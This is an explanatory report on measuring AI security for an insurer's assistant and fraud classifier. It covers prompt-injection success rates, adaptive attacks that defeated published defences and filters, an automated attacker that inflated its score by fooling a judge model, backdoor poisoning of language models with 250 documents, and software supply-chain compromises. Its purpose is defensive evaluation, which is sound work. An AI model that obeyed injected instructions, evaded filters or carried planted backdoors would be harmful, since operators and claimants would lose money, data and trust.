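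Neither rate measures whether the assistant still does its job, and an assistant that refuses everything has a perfect score against attackers. Testers should also measure usefulness under attack, the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes correctly while malicious text is present. Suppose two assistants each read 200 estimates with hidden instructions. The first follows four of the instructions and summarises 180 estimates correctly, so its attack success rate is 2% and its usefulness is 90%. The second follows none but refuses to summarise 150 estimates, so its usefulness is at most 25%. The insurer may prefer the first assistant if the worst result of an injection is a misleading summary, but may not if the assistant can pay claims.

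A model's usefulness when it is not under attack needs to be measured separately, because most documents are harmless. A filter that looks for hidden instructions has a false-alarm rate, the share of clean documents it blocks. Suppose the insurer receives 300,000 documents a year, 50 of them malicious, and buys a filter that catches 90% of the malicious ones and blocks 1% of the rest. It will raise about 3,000 false alarms and 45 true ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise this filter as 99% accurate, but only 1.5% of its alarms will be real, and staff who check them will soon expect to find nothing.

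### What a clean test of the assistant proves

Suppose testers try 300 hidden instructions on the assistant and none works. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If the true rate were 1% or more, a test this long would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The insurer can reasonably say that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero.

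At a true rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attempts in the test, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

An automated tool can make 30,000 attempts, but two people with a week to spend cannot.

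### Why real attempts are not independent

Successes cluster in real tests, so attempts are not independent, as the arithmetic above assumes. Anthropic gave both kinds of success rate for its Claude Opus 5 model in the model's July 2026 system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. In one test, an attack tool from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

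With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, so the average doesn't describe any single scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that one and zero in the other 13. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

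Clustering also makes success over many attempts less likely than the simple formula implies. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark broke through that older model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The attacks evidently succeeded early against some targets and almost never against others.

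This should only partly reassure the insurer, because it doesn't know which kind of target its assistant is. A fraud ring also learns from its failures, so its fiftieth attempt may be much better than its first. Once a document works, the ring can send it again.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test in which every attack fails. If the 300 failed attempts were ten rewordings of each of 30 documents, and rewording made little difference, the insurer has closer to 30 independent trials. With 30 trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 9.5% instead of 1%. Testers should report the number of scenarios (here, the 30 documents) as well as attempts, and calculate the interval from the scenarios unless they can show that the outcomes of attempts within a scenario are independent.

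### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many tests of language models use a fixed list of attacks that worked on an earlier model. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they tend to overstate security. Developers can train a model on the known attacks or write a filter that recognises them, and the score will improve even if a slightly different attack still works.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences address prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

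The researchers used four kinds of attacker, three automated and one human. The automated attackers repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. The first used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's internal calculations. The second was a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. For the human attackers, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

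| Approach | Defences | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on the first two; 98% on RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tested; 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more on the first three; 71% on PIGuard |
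| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task; 95% on MELON |

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest when both are tested on the same model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools, a standard attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added. The evolutionary search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A buyer who saw only the first result would have thought the undefended model secure.

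Most of the high headline success rates for prompt injection come from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting, compared with 75% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test that. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures because they didn't test them all on the same benchmark. The AgentDojo tests used 80 cases and omitted the benchmark's banking tasks, which are the closest to an insurer's payments.

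The attackers also had advantages that a fraudster may lack. Against the filters, for example, the search could use the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers allowed this because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. Keeping the defence secret helped only a little in the case of MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full details.

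On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This exaggerates the human advantage because it compares a group of people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search.

The competition's per-submission success rates were much less informative. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked with no defence and 23.8% worked with PromptGuard in place. This is probably because the two challenges attracted people of different skill or persistence, not because the filter helped the attackers. Such differences affect any rate that pools attempts from volunteers.

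The filters also reduced how many tasks the model completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence, 59% with Model Armor and 39% with either Protect AI Detector or PIGuard, the most resistant filter. Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness, but in their own results Gemini still completed 72% of tasks with PromptGuard. However, PromptGuard did little to stop the search, which succeeded in 94% of scenarios.

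The study left out designs in which the model plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the selected scenarios, the attack could not have succeeded against these designs, because the text arrives too late to change the plan. Nasr and colleagues note that such designs suit only some tasks and that filters can still block crude attacks.

### Prompt-injection results from 2026

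Developers now publish more useful figures than they did when Nasr and colleagues wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in a public competition. It covers coding, tool use and computer control, and the attackers' goals include stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. The scores below estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

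| Model | Source of the score | Attacks in the set | Safeguards outside the model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | Off | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | Off | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | Unknown | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | Unknown | 20.0% |
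| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | On | 8.5% |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The sets of attacks differ, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other, so the scores don't establish that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Neither card reports scores for Astra and Opus 5 on the same set with the same safeguards.

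Both sets are also fixed lists. Anthropic's set contains attacks that worked on several models in the competition, so it may miss a weakness that only one model has. The scores measure progress against known attacks reasonably well, but they do not show what an attacker could do after studying Opus 5 itself.

OpenAI's internal result looks better than its external one. In the internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra to resist attacks, so a high score is unsurprising. The internal figure is also an average per query, which will nearly always look better than a figure for 15 attempts.

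Anthropic has tested its models against stronger attackers in three settings. The table gives results with extended reasoning on, showing the share of attempts that succeeded and then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5, no safeguards | Sonnet 5, no safeguards | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
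| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

No model resists attacks best in every setting. Mythos 5 came close to Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in a browser, attacks succeeded against it about eight times as often as against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best in the browser and when coding, and worst when operating a computer. Results for earlier models also varied by setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment, but that when the model operated a system through its screen, an attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A later VentureBeat article praised Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8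 for separating results by setting, which it said other developers did not do.

The tests also differ in how far the attackers adapted. The attack tool in the coding test trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against Opus 5. It might have done better if it had trained against Opus 5 too. In other respects the tests favour the attacker, who knew the scenarios in advance and could make many attempts with no risk of detection.

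The absence of successful attacks in the browser test attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called it a big deal, which is fair because the same attacks broke 81 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. But "solved" is too strong, because with no successes in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 2.3%, and that assumes future attacks resemble the ones in the test. The result also comes from Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards on, including a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If the insurer builds its assistant on the bare model, the 3.70% figure is more relevant. Neither test included a repair estimate.

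### What to report with a success rate

Anyone who reports an attack success rate should give six other facts with it. The insurer's entry for a test of its assistant might look like this.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | Testers had the system prompt and a description of the filter, but not the model's weights |
| Attempt budget | 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios; testers saw each result before trying again |
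| Goal | The assistant asks the payment tool to pay a claim that the handler did not approve |
| Judge | The payment tool's log; two people read every disputed case |
| Version | The supplier's exact model identifier, the date, the system prompt's version, and which safeguards were on |
| Result and interval | 3 of 40 scenarios broken, or 7.5%; 95% interval from 1.6% to 20.4% |

Many tests use another language model as a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, and an attacker can fool that model too. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. They checked every successful attack by hand. Small errors by the judge matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.2% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, the reported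 rate will be about 1.2%, six times too high. A judge that misses successes makes the assistant look safer than it is. Checking a log of what the payment tool received avoids most of these errors, because the attacker's goal is an action that ordinary software can detect.

The interval is wide because the test covered only 40 scenarios, so whoever sets the threshold for release should consider its upper end, 20.4%, as well as the 7.5%. The same test could also yield a much lower figure if successes are counted per attempt. If the testers succeeded eight times in each of the three broken scenarios, they had 24 successes in 8,000 attempts, and a supplier could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0.3%.

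## Measuring the integrity of data, models and the build pipeline

Attack tests apply only to the version tested, so the insurer also needs records of how each model was made and a check that the live file is the one it tested. (The insurer's figures are again illustrations.)

### From photograph to live model

People or software could alter the fraud classifier at every step between the claimant's upload and the live service.

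| Step | What someone could alter | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant uploads a photograph | The stored image | A hash made on arrival |
| Staff label the photograph | The label, even weeks later | A log of who set or changed each label, and when |
| Data scientists assemble the training set | Which photographs and labels go in | A list of every photograph's hash and label, with one hash for the whole list |
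| Training software produces the weights | The code, settings, libraries or starting model | Build provenance, which ties all of these to the hash of the finished file |
| Data scientists store the weights | The file | A signature |
| An engineer compresses the weights for cheaper hardware | The compressed copy | A new signature and a record of the conversion |
| A server loads the model | The server's copy of the file | A signature check at every load |

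The data's lineage records the source of each item, every change to it and every model trained on it. ETSI, a European standards body, also has rules on hashes and data records. None of these records would reveal theft of the weights, because copying a file doesn't change it.

A single hash of the whole training set shows that something has changed but not which entry. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until only one remains. With 400,000 photographs, an analyst who compares the old tree with the new one can follow the mismatches down to a single altered label in about 19 steps (log₂ 400,000 ≈ 18.6).

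### What a model signature proves

A hash stored beside a file gives little protection, since an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature is harder to forge because the signer combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed that exact file.

A model is often a folder of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software writes a manifest listing every file's path and hash, then signs the manifest. If someone swaps a settings file, the signature check fails even if the weights are intact.

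Google (2025) released the first stable version of this software in April 2025 with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac (2025), who chairs the foundation's AI working group, announced a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing in June. According to OpenSSF, the specification works with any model format and several kinds of key.

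The developers recommend signing models through Sigstore, a service that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training software proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log. If an insider signs an unauthorised model in the company's name, the company can find the entry by monitoring the log.

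Maruseac recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a public hub, when a team selects it for an application, and when it becomes the starting point for another model. The insurer should also check the signature at every load, because someone could swap the file after deployment. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that this is impractical for very large models, because hashing time on an ordinary processor grows in proportion to file size. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte model would take more than eight minutes, but hashing a 200-megabyte image classifier would take a tenth of a second.

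Published figures on the adoption of model signing mostly concern model publishers. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. This shows that signing a whole catalogue is practical, but it does not show how many customers check the signatures.

A valid signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. If a fraudster changes the labels before training, the insurer's own software will sign the poisoned model, and every later signature check will succeed.

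### The signed file and the file in use

A developer's signature also stops applying when somebody converts the model. Many people who run language models on their own computers use quantised copies in the GGUF format, usually made by a third party from the developer's signed weights. The third party can sign its copy, but that signature would be just as valid if the copy had a backdoor.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, to see whether an outsider could repeat each conversion to GGUF and get an identical file. Of the 198 repositories that contained a usable file, 148 gave access to the source material, but none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. By their measure, outsiders could therefore verify none of the conversions.

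The zero partly reflects the measure, which requires a record that GGUF has no field for. In a small trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a common type of processor. Missing information therefore accounted for most of the problem in that trial, and publishers could supply it with little effort.

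Exact reproduction matters because an approximate comparison can miss tampering. Quantising the same model on different machines gives slightly different weights, and Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights within that variation. One compiler setting made the output identical on every machine they tested and worsened perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. An exact match still doesn't protect against full-precision weights that were prepared to become harmful when quantised.

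If the insurer's engineer compresses the fraud classifier, the insurer can avoid most of this trouble by recording the software version and settings, then signing the result. Rather than download a compressed language model from a stranger, the insurer should compress the developer's signed weights itself.

### Build levels, and an attack with valid provenance

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that grades how well a producer protects its builds and build records. Its *Build* page sets out three levels above level zero.

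| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of who built the package, how, and from what | Against mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Against tampering during the build |

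SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025, adding a separate track for how developers write, review and manage source code. The insurer can treat a training run as a build. At Build L3, a data scientist's training script could not reach the key that signs the provenance. The build levels do not cover whether the fraud labels are correct.

A May 2026 attack on TanStack, which publishes JavaScript packages that many websites use, showed why the difference between L2 and L3 matters. An outside attacker submitted a code change, and a badly configured workflow ran it with trusted access. The code planted files in a cache that the release workflow later used. Those files then read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish malicious packages. According to *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), 84 malicious versions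 of 42 packages appeared within about six minutes.

Every compromised TanStack package carried valid provenance that named the right repository and workflow. The security company StepSecurity described this provenance as Build L3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. But SLSA (2026) says the platform met only L2, because L3 forbids both the shared cache and access to the signing identity. SLSA has a reputation to defend, but its published requirements support this reading.

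SLSA also concedes that the provenance was accurate, so a customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages. The workflow's results were a better clue, since both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, but standard verification tools don't check those results.

The attack spread to AI companies' packages. Mistral (2026), a French AI developer, reported that one version of its Python package harvested credentials as soon as a program imported it. The insurer would therefore learn little from the share of its packages with valid provenance. It could learn more from the share that come from builders it has confirmed at L3, although even an L3 builder will package malicious source code.

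### Bills of materials and missing records

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For an AI system, it would include the base model, the datasets, the software libraries and the version of each. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for such lists. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that both describe a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A supplier could omit a dataset, by mistake or on purpose, and the list would not show that it was missing.

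Bills of materials are still useful because the insurer can search them in minutes, instead of telephoning every team, when someone announces that a dataset is poisoned. The entry for the document assistant will probably contain little beyond the supplier's name and the model's version, unless the contract requires more.

If the records are missing, testing the model itself may provide some evidence of its origin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These tests could show that a supposedly new model derives from an older one, but not whether the changes were malicious.

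### Files that run code when opened

The insurer has to check a model's signature before opening the file, because opening it can be enough to start an attack. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, was long a common way to store models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an instruction can call almost any Python function, including one that downloads and runs a program. The attacker's code would run with the permissions of the software that loaded the model.

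Safetensors, a newer format, stores the numbers with their names and shapes and contains no instructions to run. Converting a model to it removes this route but preserves any backdoor in the weights. The insurer should also refuse to run separate scripts that arrive with a model. A simple measure is the number of production models stored in formats that can run code, with a target of zero.

Datasets need similar care. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion into its internal systems that began with a malicious dataset in its data-processing pipeline (also reported in Mitchell, 2026, *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*). The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

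### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoning can succeed even when every signature and provenance record is valid, and it may take surprisingly few poisoned samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

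The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so each size received about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

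The researchers treated a rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up only a tiny share of the largest model's training text:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, but worked about equally well in both. The number of documents mattered much more than their percentage of the text.

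Other experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on that attack's success.

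Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and teaching a model to approve one fraudster's claims might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack, but they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the usual safety training. They describe the earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted them during pre-training.

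Even with these limits, the study implies that the percentage of clean data is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a supplier has verified 99.99% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model. The remaining 0.01% is 26 million tokens, or about 15,500 documents of the study's average length, 62 times as many as the attack needed. As the training set grows, the same percentage leaves room for more poisoned documents.

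The supplier should instead report how many documents one outsider could add or change without anyone checking them. For its fraud classifier, the insurer can count the labels that a single staff account could alter before a second person checked them. If that account could alter 2,000 labels a quarter, they would cover only 0.5% of 400,000 photographs but could be enough for an attack. The study tested language models, so its figure of 250 can't be treated as a safe limit for photographs.

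### Coverage and speed

Suppose the insurer has 40 models in production across its departments. The CISO might report six integrity measures to the board.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signing coverage | Share of production models with a valid signature | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Verification coverage | Share of production models whose server refuses a file that fails the signature check | 30 of 40 (75%) |
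| Data traceability | Share of training records with a known source and a complete log of changes | 388,000 of 400,000 (97%) |
| Hash-pinned packages | Share of software packages, including those in build tools, that are fixed to an exact file by its hash | 1,140 of 1,500 (76%) |
| Time to trace | Time from a report of a suspect data source to a full list of the models trained on it | 26 hours |
| Time to restore | Time from the decision to replace a model to a known good version in service | 6 hours |

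Verification coverage is the measure of protection, because a signature protects a model only if a server checks it. Four of the insurer's models have signatures that no server checks, so an intruder could replace them as easily as the six unsigned ones. If the insurer reported its signing coverage of 85%, it would imply that six models were exposed, when the actual number is ten.

Even the 75% depends on what counts as verification. Some servers may log a failed check and load the file anyway, or accept a valid signature from anyone. The insurer can test for this by offering each of the 30 servers an altered file and a file with a stranger's valid signature in a test environment. If two servers load either file, coverage is 28 of 40, or 70%. The total of 40 could also be wrong. If the inventory omitted five models, coverage would fall to 28 of 45, or 62%.

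The report should name the unprotected models, because a classifier that handles every claim matters more than one that sorts the post. It should also give counts alongside percentages, since data traceability of 97% still leaves 12,000 records of unknown origin.

The best way to measure the two times is a drill in which the security team picks a batch of labels, announces that a fraudster has altered them, and starts a clock. The insurer receives 120,000 claims a year, or about 329 a day, so 26 hours of tracing and six of restoring would leave about 440 claims for staff to assess by hand. A "known good" version must predate the tampering, match its recorded hash and pass the current tests, so the insurer can't restore safely until it has finished tracing.

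### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to many suppliers' language models, through a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing its version, and at some point it fetched a compromised one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived release credentials. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials.

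On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so anyone who reviewed it and assumed that the published package matched was wrong, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes.

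The discovery depended on luck. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the library reached an engineer's computer as a dependency of a code editor plugin. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it started Python itself, so copies multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. An integrity check could have detected the malicious version sooner, because it had no matching release on GitHub.

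LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI runs the index and received the first report 79 minutes after the upload. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from the library's usual traffic that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version automatically. The estimate is rough because it assumes that traffic that morning was average.

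The share of hash-pinned packages would have shown the exposure in advance. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, and customers who used it were unaffected. An insurer that had signed and verified all 40 of its models could still have installed the malware, because its model files would not have changed. Of the insurer's 1,500 packages, 360 are not pinned by hash, and the CISO would need to know whether LiteLLM was one of them. LiteLLM could have applied the same measure to its own build tools and found that Trivy was unpinned.

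Pinning only a version number is weaker than pinning a hash. Until July 2026, someone with stolen credentials could add a new file to an old PyPI release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its developer Seth Larson (quoted in Willison, 2026). Larson knew of no case in which attackers had done this.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which software refuses any package published within, say, the past three days. This would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes, so the insurer would need an exception for those. If every company waited, fewer people would find malware early by accident, and detection would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages.

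Once the news broke, the insurer would have had to find every machine that installed either version and replace every credential on it. A bill of materials that listed only the packages the insurer's developers chose would have missed a case like FutureSearch's, where the library came in with a plugin.

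## What standards and laws require across the life cycle

The insurer chose its own measures for its board report, but an auditor, customer or regulator will eventually want to compare its work with a published document. Standards bodies and governments have published several, some still in draft. Of those described here, only the EU's AI Act is law, and its security duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

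### ETSI's baseline standard

The insurer could start with ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). ETSI adopted this standard in December 2025 for AI systems that an organisation intends to deploy, including generative AI. It builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI security and on guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to Wired-Gov, a public-sector news site. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can choose whether to follow it unless a contract or regulator requires them to.

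The standard has 13 principles grouped into five phases. Each principle contains numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Provisions with a requirement | Examples of requirements | Examples of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (principles 1 to 4) | 18 of 26 | Analyse threats and manage the risks; give the system only the permissions it needs | Review the threat model regularly; build in human oversight |
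| Development (5 to 9) | 22 of 31 | Keep an inventory; test before release | Use independent security testers; make sure that a known good state can be restored |
| Deployment (10) | 4 of 5 | Tell users how the system will use their data, and how it may fail | Help users during and after an incident |
| Maintenance (11 and 12) | 3 of 8 | Supply security updates where possible; log what the system and its users do | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again; analyse the logs |
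| End of life (13) | 2 of 2 | Securely delete data and configuration details | None |

The standard requires less once a system is in use. Three of the eight maintenance provisions contain a requirement, compared with 44 of the 62 provisions for earlier phases. An organisation could therefore keep logs, never review them and still meet the standard, which is a weakness because a model's behaviour can change after release.

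Some requirements are also narrower than they first appear. ETSI requires organisations to analyse threats, but only recommends that they cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning and membership inference. It requires developers to test everything they release, but only recommends that they treat a major update as a new version, and it doesn't define "major". A supplier could therefore argue that its earlier tests still cover an updated model. Another provision partly closes this gap by requiring the supplier to analyse the threats again whenever somebody introduces or changes a setting, but it doesn't require new tests.

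### Developers, operators and data custodians

ETSI divides most of the duties among three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. One organisation can have several roles.

The insurer fills all three roles for its fraud classifier. For the document assistant, the supplier is the developer of the language model, and the insurer is the system operator and the custodian of the claim documents. The insurer is probably a developer too, because it built a system around the supplier's model by writing the system prompt and connecting the tools. It therefore cannot assume that every duty marked "developer" belongs to the supplier.

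Two of the requirements would change the way many companies buy AI. Anyone who plans to use a model released by somebody else must rerun its evaluations, so the insurer cannot simply file the supplier's test report. System operators must also tell users before updating a model, which the insurer can do only if it knows about the update in advance. ETSI requires suppliers to give notice only of security updates. For other changes, it recommends that they help customers respond, for example by offering an early preview or continued access to a named version. The insurer should write that help into the contract.

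ETSI's categories don't clearly cover claimants. An honest customer whose photograph the classifier flags doesn't use the system, so isn't an end-user. ETSI also has a category of "affected entities", but defines it as people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect, which, read literally, excludes that customer too. This may be a drafting slip, but the insurer should include claimants in its incident plans either way.

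### ISO guidance and ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27090, the October 2026 standard, gives advice instead of requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. It covers at least a dozen threats in about a page each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and assets. The insurer's team could use this annex to check its STRIDE threat list, especially for stages such as training that ordinary security reviews tend to skip.

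The security firm IsecT says in its commentary on *ISO/IEC 27090* that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely leaves out accidents, design flaws and insiders. The insurer's label store is most exposed to the insurer's own staff, so the insurer would need other guidance for that risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against it. The certificate is evidence that those processes exist and that people follow them, which is useful when the insurer chooses a supplier. It doesn't measure any model, so a certified supplier could still sell one that follows hidden instructions in a fifth of test scenarios.

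### The NIST drafts and their new names

Neither of NIST's two main projects on AI security is finished. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues issued it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. An initial public draft comes next, before any final version. In November 2026, NIST's page for the profile still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

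Comments on the December draft of the Cyber AI Profile may change it a good deal. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the themes participants raised at a January meeting about the draft: the Profile's stability over time, the need for consistent terms, and ideas for more specific guidance based on risk. A company that rebuilt its security programme around the draft might have to redo some of the work.

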